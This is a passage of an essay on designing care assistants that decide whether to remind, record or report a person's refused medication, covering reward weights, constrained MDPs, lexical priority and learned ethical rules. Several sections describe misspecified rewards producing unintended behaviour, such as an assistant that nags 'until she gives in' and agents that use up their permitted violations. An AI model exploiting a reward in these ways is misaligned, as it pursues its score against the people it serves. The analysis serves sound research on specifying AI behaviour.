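Whoever chooses the weights should test how much the resulting policy depends on them. Researchers often skip this step. According to *Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models* (2016), most medical studies that use MDPs don't examine how much confidence their recommended policies deserve. COACH's designers set their rewards partly by trial and error, which appears to be normal practice. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed rewards for self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process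 had adjusted the rewards until the car behaved well.

Knox and colleagues could check nine of the reward functions, one of which was for a racing game. Seven gave a higher total reward to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. All nine scored driving above staying at home even for a car only as safe as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The designers didn't intend this, and had apparently never worked out how their reward functions would score cases they weren't looking at.

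A similar check for an assistant could go as follows.

1. **Compare pairs of outcomes that people agree about.** Most people would say that twenty reminders in an afternoon are worse than one phone call to a care worker the person likes. If the reward function ranks them the other way round, it is wrong, whatever the correct weights are.

2. **Turn the weights into risks.** Suppose a stroke counts as a loss of 10,000. With $w = 5$, reporting beats recording as soon as the missed dose adds more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of a stroke. Residents and doctors can say whether that is too cautious, which they could hardly do for "$w = 5$".

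3. **Find the points where the policy changes.** For $h = 20$ they are $w = 2.5$ and $w = 20$, so an argument over whether $w$ is 5 or 10 doesn't matter. In larger models the designer can't try every sequence of decisions, but Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity analysis in Markov decision processes with uncertain reward parameters*, show how to analyse uncertain rewards directly from the Bellman equations.

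4. **Change several numbers together.** With $h = 20$, lowering $w$ to 3 makes no difference to the policy, and neither does raising $c$ to 1.5. Doing both makes the assistant report at once, because $0.4 \times 3$ is less than 1.5. Testing one number at a time would miss this.

5. **Draw weights at random from a plausible range.** If $w$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10 and $h = 4$, reminding and then recording is best in 67% of draws. Reminding and then reporting is best in 17%, and reporting at once in another 17%. The percentages depend on the range, so the designer should repeat the exercise with weights from residents, relatives and care workers separately. An average of the three groups could hide the fact that they disagree.

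6. **Change what the model contains.** *Strengthening the evidence-base of integrated care for people with multi-morbidity in Europe*, which compares care programmes on several criteria, includes a test that leaves out the most dominant criterion. The designer should also add things that are missing, such as the person's trust in the assistant, and vary the available actions. Allowing unlimited reminders turned "remind, then record" into "remind until she gives in" with every weight unchanged, so a test of the weights alone would not have found the nagging.

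If the policy stays the same across the range of weights that reasonable people accept, the exact weights matter little. If it changes within that range, taking the middle value only hides the disagreement, and the designer should ask the person being helped. A resident may answer that nobody should ever report her refusals, however serious the illness, and no finite $w$ can represent that answer.

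## Protecting autonomy with constraints and priorities

A designer can represent that answer by removing reports from the reward and limiting them with a constraint instead. The assistant then chooses the policy that is best for the person's health among those that keep reports within the limit, which can be zero. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, finds that researchers commonly treat ethics either as an extra reward or as a constraint. It recommends that they now focus on how to represent ethics in these terms, which is also the hard part here.

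### Separating the task from the ethics

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, object to putting ethics in the reward because small changes to a reward can greatly change behaviour, and because the sum converts incommensurable things into each other without anyone saying so. Their framework has three parts. The decision-making model is an MDP that describes only the task. The ethical context holds the information needed to judge the assistant's conduct, such as a list of forbidden states. The moral principle $\rho$ uses that information to sort every policy into moral or immoral. The system then solves

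$$\max_\pi V^\pi \quad \text{subject to } \rho(\pi).$$

Some earlier systems checked each action just before the robot took it. This one evaluates whole policies, so it can avoid a step that looks harmless but causes problems later.

To find the best moral policy, the computer works with **occupancy measures**. The occupancy $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the assistant takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. If $d(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, the ordinary MDP becomes a linear programme:

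$$\max_{\mu \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,R(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \mu(s',a) = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a) \;\text{ for every } s'$$

The condition means that the assistant acts in a state exactly as often as it arrives there. The moral principle adds further conditions on $\mu$. If these are linear too, standard methods can solve the problem. The assistant then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)$ divided by the total occupancy of $s$.

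Svegliato and colleagues also define a **price of morality**, the largest difference, across all states, between the value of the best policy overall and the value of the best moral policy.

### Three ways to write the moral principle

They give three examples, each a deliberately simplified version of an ethical theory:

- Divine command theory becomes a set of forbidden states. The policy may not take any action that has any chance of leading to one.
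- Prima facie duties are duties that can conflict with and outweigh each other. Neglecting a duty incurs a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a tolerance $\tau$.
- Virtue ethics becomes a set of examples. The policy may take an action in a state only if a moral exemplar has taken that action in that state.

The first rules out any action that might lead to a forbidden state. If a designer forbids the state "someone else knows about the missed dose", for example, the assistant can't remind the person aloud when a visitor might overhear. The second reintroduces weights, because the penalties determine how much of one duty the assistant may neglect to fulfil another. The third permits no action in a state the exemplars never encountered, so the assistant has to avoid unfamiliar situations, which is difficult in someone's home.

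Svegliato and colleagues tested the framework on simulated self-driving cars, where the reward was a short journey. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the value of the fastest policy, on three routes:

| What the car had to respect | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: driving above the speed limit | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Forbidden: also normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21% | 22% | 28% |
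| Duties, with a tolerance of 3 | 16% | 17% | 24% |
| Duties, with a tolerance of 9 | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Example of cautious drivers | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Same, but avoiding highways and crowded places | 41% | 94% | 30% |

The second and fifth rows are identical because both allow the same speeds, although one represents divine commands and the other virtue. The content the designer gives the ethical context therefore matters more than the theory it is named after.

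In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics each tried to program a car so that it would commit certain driving offences at most once per journey on average and never commit a more serious one. They did this once by changing the reward and once by defining duties and a tolerance. Every policy made with duties was optimal and met the requirements, while most of those made with rewards were too slow or broke the limit. The experts also took less time with duties, 24 minutes on average compared with 45. Neither the simulations nor the user study concerned care.

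### The missed dose under a constraint

The missed-dose example shows how such a limit affects a refusal. As in the weighted version, a missed dose has a penalty of $h = 20$, a reminder has a penalty of $c = 1$, and a reminder works with probability $p = 0.4$. A report now has no penalty in the reward and counts only towards the constraint.

| Highest permitted chance of a report | Best policy | Expected loss |
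|---|---|---|
| No limit | Report at once | 0 |
| 0.1 | Remind; after a second refusal, report one person in six | 11 |
| 0 | Remind, then record | 13 |

The middle row follows from the occupancies. A reminder fails 60% of the time, so the state "refused twice" has an occupancy of 0.6. The constraint allows reports for 0.1 of this, so the assistant reports 0.1/0.6, or one in six, of the people who refuse twice. It records the other 0.5, and the expected loss is $1 + 0.5 \times 20 = 11$. Reporting a tenth of people at once and reminding the rest would give a higher expected loss, $0.9 \times 13 = 11.7$, because some of those reported would have taken the tablet after a reminder.

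The expected loss from the limit is 11, measured from the start of the episode. The price of morality, as formally defined, is higher because it is measured at the worst state. Just after a second refusal, the expected loss is $\tfrac{5}{6} \times 20 \approx 16.7$, and under a complete ban it is 20.

The constraint still implies an exchange rate. Near the limit of 0.1, each extra report would avoid a loss of 20, so the limit implies a weight of 20 per report. The weighted version switched between recording and reporting a second refusal at this same weight, but no weight selects one person in six for reporting. This may also explain why the experts did so badly with rewards. Their instructions set a limit on an average. A tolerance expresses that limit directly, while a reward usually produces an average above or below it.

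### Is the lottery acceptable?

This kind of lottery occurs in other problems too. With a tolerance of 9, the simulated car chose at random between normal and high speed on its first road, so that it used up the full tolerance.

The lottery gives everyone the same protection and loses less health than a ban. But the person the assistant reports did just what the other five did, and was chosen only at random. Lotteries are a fair way to share something scarce among people with equal claims, so a lottery makes sense if the limit exists because a care worker can follow up only so many reports. If the limit exists to protect autonomy, nothing is scarce, since the assistant could leave all six people alone. Reporting someone who refuses twice either wrongs them, in which case the lottery wrongs one person in six, or doesn't, in which case it is unclear why the other five need protecting.

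The designer could rule out random policies. The limit of 0.1 would then have the same effect as a complete ban, with a loss of 13, because the assistant can't report everyone who refuses twice and has no way to choose among them. A better solution is to look for a relevant difference, such as earlier missed doses or signs of confusion, and add it to the state so that the assistant has a reason for each report.

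### Trading one person's override for another's

Differences between people create another problem, because a limit on the average can leave one person unprotected. Suppose the limit of 0.1 is an average over ten residents who have each missed one dose, so that the assistant may make one report among them on average. The penalty for a missed dose is 20 for nine of them and 40 for the tenth. The best policy reports the tenth resident every time she refuses twice, which uses 0.6 of a report, and divides the remaining 0.4 among the others, for instance by reporting each of them after 7% of their second refusals. The assistant stays within its limit because it rarely reports the others, but the tenth resident has no protection once she has refused twice.

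Giving each resident a separate limit prevents this, but an average can still hide a bad week behind several good ones. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, argue that harm in one episode isn't undone by good conduct in another. They therefore judge each episode separately. If $R$ is the reward in an episode and $v$ the number of violations, their program maximises the average of

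$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - v$$

where $k$ is the number of violations allowed and $\sigma$ is a smooth switch between 0 and 1. While the episode is within its budget, the switch is close to 1 and the reward counts. Once the program exceeds the budget, the switch drops to almost 0 and nearly all the reward for that episode is lost.

They tested this in a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. With no penalty, the program killed at least one in 95% of episodes. The table compares three remedies at similar levels of reward:

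| | Average reward | Episodes with more than one killing | Killings per episode in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted penalty | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The gap between the first two rows is small, but it was much larger in a second version of the game, where the violation was cutting too much wood. There the program with a budget had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the program with a limit on the average. That test is less reliable, partly because one training run failed. The methods were indistinguishable on averages alone, so a designer who checks only the average number of overrides would not notice the difference.

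A budget per episode also removes the need to randomise. Once the state includes the number of violations so far, the problem is an ordinary MDP again and has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. If an episode covers a single missed dose, a budget of zero bans reporting it and a budget of one sets no limit. If an episode lasts a month, an assistant with a budget of one could save its report for the most dangerous refusal.

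But a program with a budget for violations can easily end up using it. In the first game, the program with a budget of one still killed an animal in about half of its episodes. Singh and colleagues intended this, and set the penalty for a permitted killing below what the program gained from it. A designer who allows one report a month without a further penalty should expect the assistant to make that report.

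### When no policy is allowed

Constraints can also rule out every policy. Suppose the designer allows reports for at most 10% of people and missed doses for at most 20%. If a reminder fails 60% of the time and the assistant may report only 10% of people, at least 50% will miss the dose, so no policy can meet both limits.

Ramanayake and Nallur's reminder robot would have the same problem if its designers forbade the state "the care worker knows", because reporting and recording both lead to that state.

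Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable. They advise the developer to reconsider its moral implications, and then perhaps to extend the model or adjust the ethical context, if that is safe. Extending the model is often better, because the conflict may arise from giving the robot too few actions to choose from. For example, the developer could let the robot leave a refusal out of the log or contact a friend the person has chosen. Loosening a limit until some policy satisfies it is quicker, but the limit then depends on what the robot can currently do.

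When requirements conflict, an assistant already in someone's home can't wait for its developer to decide which one to prioritize, so it needs a rule for deciding. The simplest rule is to rank the requirements by priority.

### Ranking autonomy and health

Under lexical priority, the assistant first finds the policies that do best on the higher value, and uses the lower value only to choose among them. If a report reduces autonomy by 5 units and a reminder reduces it by 1, an assistant that ranks autonomy first records the missed dose at once without reminding the person, even if the medicine is insulin, because no gain in health can make up for the small loss of autonomy. An assistant that ranks health first reminds the person and then reports, since an immediate report is dominated.

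When values are fine-grained numbers, exact ties are rare, so the lower-priority value hardly ever matters. Designers can avoid this by ignoring small differences in the higher-priority value. They could also count only overrides, not reminders, as losses of autonomy. The assistant then reminds her once and records the refusal. The formula with the smooth switch is a version of the first solution, since it ignores differences in autonomy until the assistant has used up its budget.

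Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, rank avoiding harm above doing good. Each step in their model can promote or demote a list of values, some positive, such as honesty, and some negative, such as greed. The reward has four separate counts: good caused, harm caused, good undone and harm repaired. The assistant first minimises

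$$\text{harm caused} - \text{harm repaired} + \epsilon \times \text{harm repaired}, \qquad 0 < \epsilon < 1$$

and then, among the policies that remain, does as much good as it can. The last term stops the assistant from harming someone and then making amends as if nothing had happened. Causing one harm scores 1, causing two and repairing one scores $1 + \epsilon$, and causing two and repairing neither scores 2. In their example the third policy does the most good but still comes last.

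This ranking doesn't settle cases of refused help, where intervening and holding back both cause harm. If neglect and intrusion are both negative values, a missed dose and a report count as one harm each. A missed painkiller also counts the same as missed insulin, because a step either promotes a value or it doesn't. Stojanovski and colleagues leave rankings among the values themselves to future work.

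### A weight that is large enough

A designer can sometimes get the effect of lexical priority from an ordinary weighted sum. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, calls this ethical embedding. The agent has a reward $R_0$ for its own task, a penalty $R_N$ for breaking norms and a reward $R_E$ for praiseworthy acts. A policy is ethical if it does as well as possible on both $R_N$ and $R_E$, so praiseworthy acts can't make up for broken norms. The agent then learns from the single reward

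$$R = R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E).$$

The theorem is that if at least one ethical policy exists, some weight $w$ is large enough that every policy with the highest total reward is ethical and does as well on the task as any ethical policy can. To prove this, note that each unethical deterministic policy scores worse than an ethical policy on the second part of the sum, so its total reward is lower once $w$ is high enough. A finite MDP has a finite number of deterministic policies, so one weight can be high enough for all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) contains a similar result.

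In Rodríguez Soto's example, a robot finds rubbish in its way. It can throw it at another robot, push it aside harmlessly or take it to a bin:

| Policy | Task | Norms | Praise | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it at the other robot | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | $w$ is below 0.24 |
| Push it aside harmlessly | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | $w$ is between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | $w$ is above 0.7 |

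The last threshold is a weight of $w = 0.7$, where $0.59 + 2.4w$ equals 2.27. With a weight of 0.71, a simulated robot learned to take the rubbish to the bin.

If the ethical requirement is never to report the missed dose, any weight above $h = 20$ is enough. A finite weight can therefore satisfy a resident who rejects reporting "however serious the illness", provided the model has an upper limit on how serious an illness can be. But the guarantee covers only the model for which the designer calculated the weight. If the same robot later looks after someone for whom $h = 2{,}000$, a weight of 21 will no longer prevent it from reporting a missed dose, because the weight must now be above 2,000.

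The theorem also assumes that one policy can be best on every ethical count. This is reasonable when ethics conflicts with a robot's convenience, but when a person refuses help, two moral considerations conflict. If avoiding reports and preventing missed doses both count as ethical, no policy does best on both, and the theorem doesn't apply. The designer can make it apply again by moving the person's health into the task reward. Treating reports as the constraint in Svegliato and colleagues' framework does the same thing, because it puts the person's health in what they call an "amoral" model, which held travel time in the self-driving car example.

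### Rules about order, and reasons

Some requirements concern the order of events, which a count of violations captures badly. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, imagine a home-care robot that reminds someone to take medicine, helps with the shower and makes breakfast. Its reward favours finishing quickly. But breakfast should follow the shower on most days, medicine should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. They write such requirements in deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission, using statements about probability over time. The limit on reports could become

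$$P_{\ge 0.9}\big(\neg\,\text{reported} \;\;\mathcal{U}\;\; (\text{taken} \lor \text{recorded})\big)$$

or "with probability at least 0.9, there is no report before the person takes the dose or the assistant records it as missed". Here $\mathcal{U}$ means "until".

Makarova and Abbas's program starts with a policy that satisfies the formula. In each state, it considers only the actions that keep the probability high enough, and switches to one of them if this increases the reward. It uses only non-random policies, so for the home-care robot, which they did not build, the missed dose would cost 13 under this formula, not 11. The program can also get stuck on a policy that no single change improves, even though a better one exists. Occasional random changes help, but in one test on a model with six states, the program found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs, even with the best setting.

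Other researchers want the assistant to act on reasons. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), a robot has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. Its rules include waiting if someone is on the bridge, so as not to knock them into the water, and rescuing anyone who is drowning. A ranking determines which rule prevails when the robot can't follow both. The robot works out which obligations apply, and a **shield** then removes every action that doesn't fit them. A "moral judge", who can be a human, corrects the robot by naming what it should have done and why, and the robot adds the missing rule or ranking.

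Ranked rules suit cases where a person refuses help better than a limit alone does. One rule could tell the assistant to respect a refusal, and a higher-ranked rule could tell it to call someone if the person seems confused. The assistant could then cite the second rule as its reason for calling. If two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, though, the robot's choice is again random.

The prototype in Dargasz's (2025) *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* learned rules from feedback and followed them in simulations of the bridge. A shield enforces prohibitions, while a separately trained network carries out duties such as rescue. Dargasz discusses the possible objection that this approach neglects consequences and their probabilities. If rescue ranks above waiting, the robot will push one person off the bridge to reach another already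 in the water, which Dargasz considers arguably justifiable. Similarly, a rule about dangerous missed doses would apply whether the chance of harm was 1% or 60%, unless someone wrote separate rules.

### Testing whether agents follow a ranking

Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, provide 98 small simulated worlds for testing whether a learning program respects a ranking of norms. Most are variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it or pushes a bystander in front of it. A "morality chain" ranks the norms, for example putting "don't personally harm anyone" above "minimise deaths". Each norm gets a score from 0 to 1, and the overall score is a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher weight is

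$$w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ge i} w_j\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is the smallest difference that matters. With $\beta = 0.01$, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and a third norm at the top would have a weight of 20,200. A program can therefore score 200/201, or 0.995, on a chain of two norms while completely failing the lower one.

Rosen and colleagues compared five programs. One acted at random and one learned only from the task reward. A third subtracted a weighted moral cost from its reward, and the last two, called PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, treated the moral cost as a constraint. Here are three of the 14 published comparisons:

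| | Random | Task only | Weighted cost | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert a trolley | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.935 | 0.024 | 0.890 |
| Push a bystander | 0.508 | 0.520 | 0.889 | 0.520 | 0.764 |
| Push, divert or sacrifice itself | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.996 | 0.625 | 0.849 |

The weighted cost did best in all 14 scenarios. PPO-Lagrangian did worse than acting at random in 13 of them, and CPO did so in two. Giving a program a constraint therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn to respect it, and a well-chosen penalty may work better. But both constrained programs received the whole chain as a single cost, so the tests don't show how they would do with a separate constraint for each norm. The scenarios also don't cover refused help, because the people on the tracks can be harmed or saved but can't turn the robot away.

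### Should autonomy come first?

All these methods leave the ranking to the designer. Sorell and Draper put autonomy first, above safety and social contact, for older people who can make their own decisions. They argue that an older person is no less an adult than a younger one. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for meals and laundry, but her disapproval doesn't normally decide whom he sees. Treating an older man differently would require showing that age has made him less able to run his own life. Poor mobility doesn't show this, and neither does forgetfulness, since nobody takes decisions away from a forgetful 40-year-old. He therefore keeps the right to make his own mistakes and take the consequences. Sorell and Draper add that the older person may even have to be the one who decides what counts as an emergency.

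This is a good argument against giving older people less say than everyone else, but it doesn't show that autonomy should have absolute priority for anyone. Absolute priority is hardest to accept when death is likely. Suppose a woman with diabetes has ignored every reminder about her insulin and now seems drowsy. Under a strict ranking, the system would spare her one unwelcome phone call rather than try to save her life.

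The objection can't rest only on the size of the loss, because the religious patient who refused an antibiotic could also have died, and the Andersons thought his doctor should accept his refusal. But his doctor could find out why he refused, whereas the assistant has only the woman's silence to go on. Missed insulin can itself cause confusion, so the chance that she isn't really refusing rises with the danger. Also, if the assistant calls someone unnecessarily, she can send them away, but if it wrongly stays silent, nobody can put that right. Even if nine in ten such women had made an informed choice, leaving the tenth alone would not respect any choice of hers.

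This supports a limited exception. When death is likely and nobody has established that the person is refusing competently, the assistant should call someone to check on her, but not to force the insulin on her. The exception doesn't apply if she has already made an informed refusal that covers this situation. Overriding that refusal would need a different argument, that high enough stakes can defeat a constraint. The exception also needs a threshold for how likely death must be. Unlike the weight on a report, this threshold is something she can understand and set in advance, which fits Sorell and Draper's view about emergencies.

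Public opinion doesn't clearly support either ranking. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll with 325 responses about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor has told her to stop drinking, and Jack, a severely obese man who has had a stroke and asks for junk food. More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time when the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so when someone else did. They split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter. One respondent suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey, and another that the patient and doctor go through the programming together.

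## Learning the trade-off from moral judgements that disagree

A designer can collect people's verdicts on particular cases and have a program look for a rule that fits them, instead of choosing weights or a ranking. Most people find it easier to say what a doctor should do about one patient than to say how much autonomy is worth in units of health. The Andersons' reminder robot got its principle this way. The method began with MedEthEx, a program that advised health-care workers on what to do when a patient refuses treatment.

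### Scoring the cases

Anderson and colleagues started from the prima facie duties of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people should use their intuition when duties conflict. They worried that relying on intuition would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, so they tried to extract a rule from ethicists' intuitions.

An expert first scores each action on three duties. The scores for preventing harm and for doing good run from −2 to +2. For autonomy, trying again to change the patient's mind scores −1, accepting a refusal that isn't fully autonomous scores +1, and accepting a fully autonomous one scores +2. Forcing treatment on the patient would score −2, but nobody does that in this dilemma.

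Take the religious believer who refuses a life-saving antibiotic. Accepting his refusal scores (−2, −2, +2) for harm, benefit and autonomy, and trying again scores (+2, +2, −1). The ethicists' verdict is to accept, so the program subtracts the scores for trying again from those for accepting, which gives (−4, −4, +3). It learned from four such cases:

| The patient refuses | Verdict | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
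|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Medicine for the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy, having convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The same four cases with the actions swapped serve as examples of wrong verdicts. The program then uses **inductive logic programming**, which searches for logical rules that hold in all the right examples and none of the wrong ones. It takes one case, finds minimum values for the three differences that let this case in and keep every wrong example out, and makes those minimums as loose as it can. It repeats this until the rules cover all the cases. With $\Delta_H$, $\Delta_B$ and $\Delta_A$ for the differences in harm,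 benefit and autonomy, MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these lines is true:

$$\Delta_A \ge 3$$

$$\Delta_H \ge -1 \;\text{ and }\; \Delta_B \ge -3 \;\text{ and }\; \Delta_A \ge -1$$

$$\Delta_H \ge 1 \;\text{ and }\; \Delta_A \ge -2$$

$$\Delta_B \ge 3 \;\text{ and }\; \Delta_A \ge -2$$

In words, the health-care worker should try again if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept it.

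The dilemma has 18 possible cases (three levels of harm, three of benefit, and a refusal that is or isn't fully autonomous). The four lines give the right verdict in 9, 2, 6 and 1 of these cases, respectively. The top line's nine cases are exactly those in which the refusal is fully autonomous. Whoever judges a refusal to be fully autonomous has therefore determined the verdict before the program compares anything, and the program doesn't learn how to make that judgement.

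Anderson and colleagues used logical rules because they thought weights couldn't express how the duties relate. With these scores, they were right. Let $h$, $b$ and $a$ be positive weights on harm, benefit and autonomy. The believer's case requires $3a > 4(h+b)$, and the cancer patient's requires $h+b > a$. Together these imply $3a > 4a$, which is impossible. But if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +6 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.6 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 verdicts.

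The learned rule is also unreliable beyond those 18 cases. Suppose two actions are equal on harm and autonomy, but one is better by 2 on benefit. The second line is then true in both directions, so each action counts as preferable to the other. This never happens in the original dilemma, where the actions always differ on autonomy by at least 2. Anderson and colleagues accept that parts of the rule are speculative and would tighten it when a counterexample turned up, an approach that is less risky for a system that advises doctors than for a robot.

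### From adviser to reminder robot

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, describe GenEth, a later program that works with an ethicist to find such principles in other areas. One of these is reminding people to take medicine. Suppose that a person refuses a dose and that missing it will do some harm. Saying nothing scores −1 for harm and +1 for autonomy, while notifying an overseer scores +1 and −1. The ethicist's verdict is to notify, so the differences are +2 and −2. From cases like this, GenEth learned that the robot should notify the overseer if

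$$\Delta_H \ge 1, \quad\text{or}\quad \Delta_B \ge 3, \quad\text{or}\quad \big(\Delta_H \ge -1 \text{ and } \Delta_B \ge -3 \text{ and } \Delta_A \ge -1\big).$$

If the medicine would only make the person slightly more comfortable, the differences are 0 for harm, +2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. None of the three conditions is met, so the robot leaves the person alone.

The condition $\Delta_H \ge 1$ doesn't depend on autonomy, so if notifying prevents any harm, the robot notifies, however well informed the refusal was. In MedEthEx, by contrast, a fully autonomous refusal prevails whatever the harm. The believer's doctor therefore shouldn't even raise the antibiotic again, but a reminder robot would report his refusal. The Andersons could reply that a report is only a message and that the overseer can still respect the refusal. Even so, the same researchers used much the same method to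 derive two principles that disagree about a case the researchers treated as clear.

Anderson and Anderson give the example of an imagined care-home robot called EthEl. EthEl tells a resident that his medicine is due, but he is talking to someone and says he'll take it later. The medicine is for his comfort, so the robot accepts this and continues its rounds. By the next reminder, a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. He ignores the reminder, so the robot explains the problem and, when he doesn't answer, tells a nurse. Between reminders it fetches a book for someone and monitors its battery, because it ranks all its possible actions by the same principle. Slides published by Internet2 (2017) show a later version with seven duties, one of which is to stay ready for work. In that version, warning the person scores −1 for autonomy and notifying someone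 scores −2.

### What the agreed cases can support

The Andersons prefer Ross's duties to utilitarianism partly because duties allow for exceptions. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, reply that this begs the question by assuming the exceptions are needed. They defend a satisficing hedonistic utilitarianism, under which an act need only produce a good enough balance of pleasure over pain, not the best possible one. They argue that this theory gives the same verdict as Ross's duties in the Andersons' own example, a robot that must decide when to override an elderly patient.

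That is quite plausible, given how easily a weighted sum matches the 18 verdicts once a single score changes. It even helps someone building a robot, because the robot can act without anyone settling which theory is true. But it makes agreed verdicts poor evidence for the theory behind them. To tell the theories apart, a designer would need cases where the theories give different verdicts. Ethicists probably disagree about many of those cases too, and the Andersons leave cases that ethicists disagree about out of the training.

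Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to any reliance on ethicists. They cite evidence that irrelevant features of a situation sway moral intuitions, and that professional ethicists are not much better than anyone else in this respect. By their own account, however, the evidence about professionals concerns how well ethicists' behaviour matches their beliefs, so it bears only indirectly on their intuitions. Hooker and Kim also object to scoring autonomy as a number. If a company could please 10,000 shareholders by having an innocent manager jailed, they argue, the system would need to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to prevent it, but −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder.

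This objection works against a weighted sum but is weaker against the learned rules, which don't add the duties together. In MedEthEx, no amount of benefit can outweigh a fully autonomous refusal. The objection is stronger against the notification principle, under which even a small harm outweighs any loss of autonomy.

The Andersons answered other critics in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint article in which each contributor replies separately. They point out that many dilemmas in elder care are not matters of life and death, and they say that machines should not act autonomously at all where ethicists have no consensus. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have to choose anyway, since not choosing is also a choice. A robot is in that position when someone has just refused a tablet in front of it. Its designers can keep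 it out of the home, but once it is there, saying nothing amounts to accepting the refusal.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) expect people to agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. The joint article gives some reason for doubt, because the Andersons and another contributor, Erica Neely, defend the same research programme but would score one of the critics' examples differently. In that example, a patient asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. The Andersons would have the robot follow the doctor's instructions, refusing the wine and contacting the doctor if she had asked it to. Neely begins with what the patient agreed to when the robot arrived, but adds that patients may withdraw from treatment and that the harm from the wine might not matter to someone who is dying.

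### Asking the people affected

The moral judgements could come from the people who would live or work with the robot. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) studied plans for a Swiss nursing home's robot, which would remind residents about therapy sessions and walk them there. They recruited five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, people chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks and explained why. There were also two 90-minute focus groups, one for staff and one for residents.

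All the groups agreed that a resident who refuses to go to therapy should have the final say. They differed on what should happen before and after that:

- **Persuasion.** Every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage the person before accepting a refusal. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice. Two of the relatives wanted the robot to show some authority, as long as it was polite.
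- **Telling staff.** Caregivers and therapists wanted to hear about refusals so that they could step in.
- **Going back alone.** Some residents wanted to return from therapy without the robot. One didn't want to tell it where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. Caregivers worried about falls, and one said that safety comes first when a resident can't judge the danger.

That caregiver also mentioned that staff can't find such residents afterwards. This concerns the staff's time as well as the resident's good, and a program that learned only from the verdict "safety first" would not distinguish the two. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify the staff. They describe this as a balance between autonomy and safety, but to a resident who wanted to be left alone, it may seem much like being reported.

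Draper and Sorell had argued that autonomy should rank first. In an earlier and larger study, *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (2016), they used the same focus groups as Jenkins and Draper to find out whether older people and carers shared this ranking. The participants generally did, except when someone was in serious danger.

The case of Louis, who often falls and doesn't want his family alerted, was the exception. The predominant view in all the groups, including those of older people, was that the robot should call for help after a bad fall even against his wishes. Most would let him choose whom it called and, within limits, how long it waited, but they wouldn't let him turn the alert off. Paid carers were the least willing to compromise, and one said they couldn't go on supporting Louis at home unless he accepted the alert.

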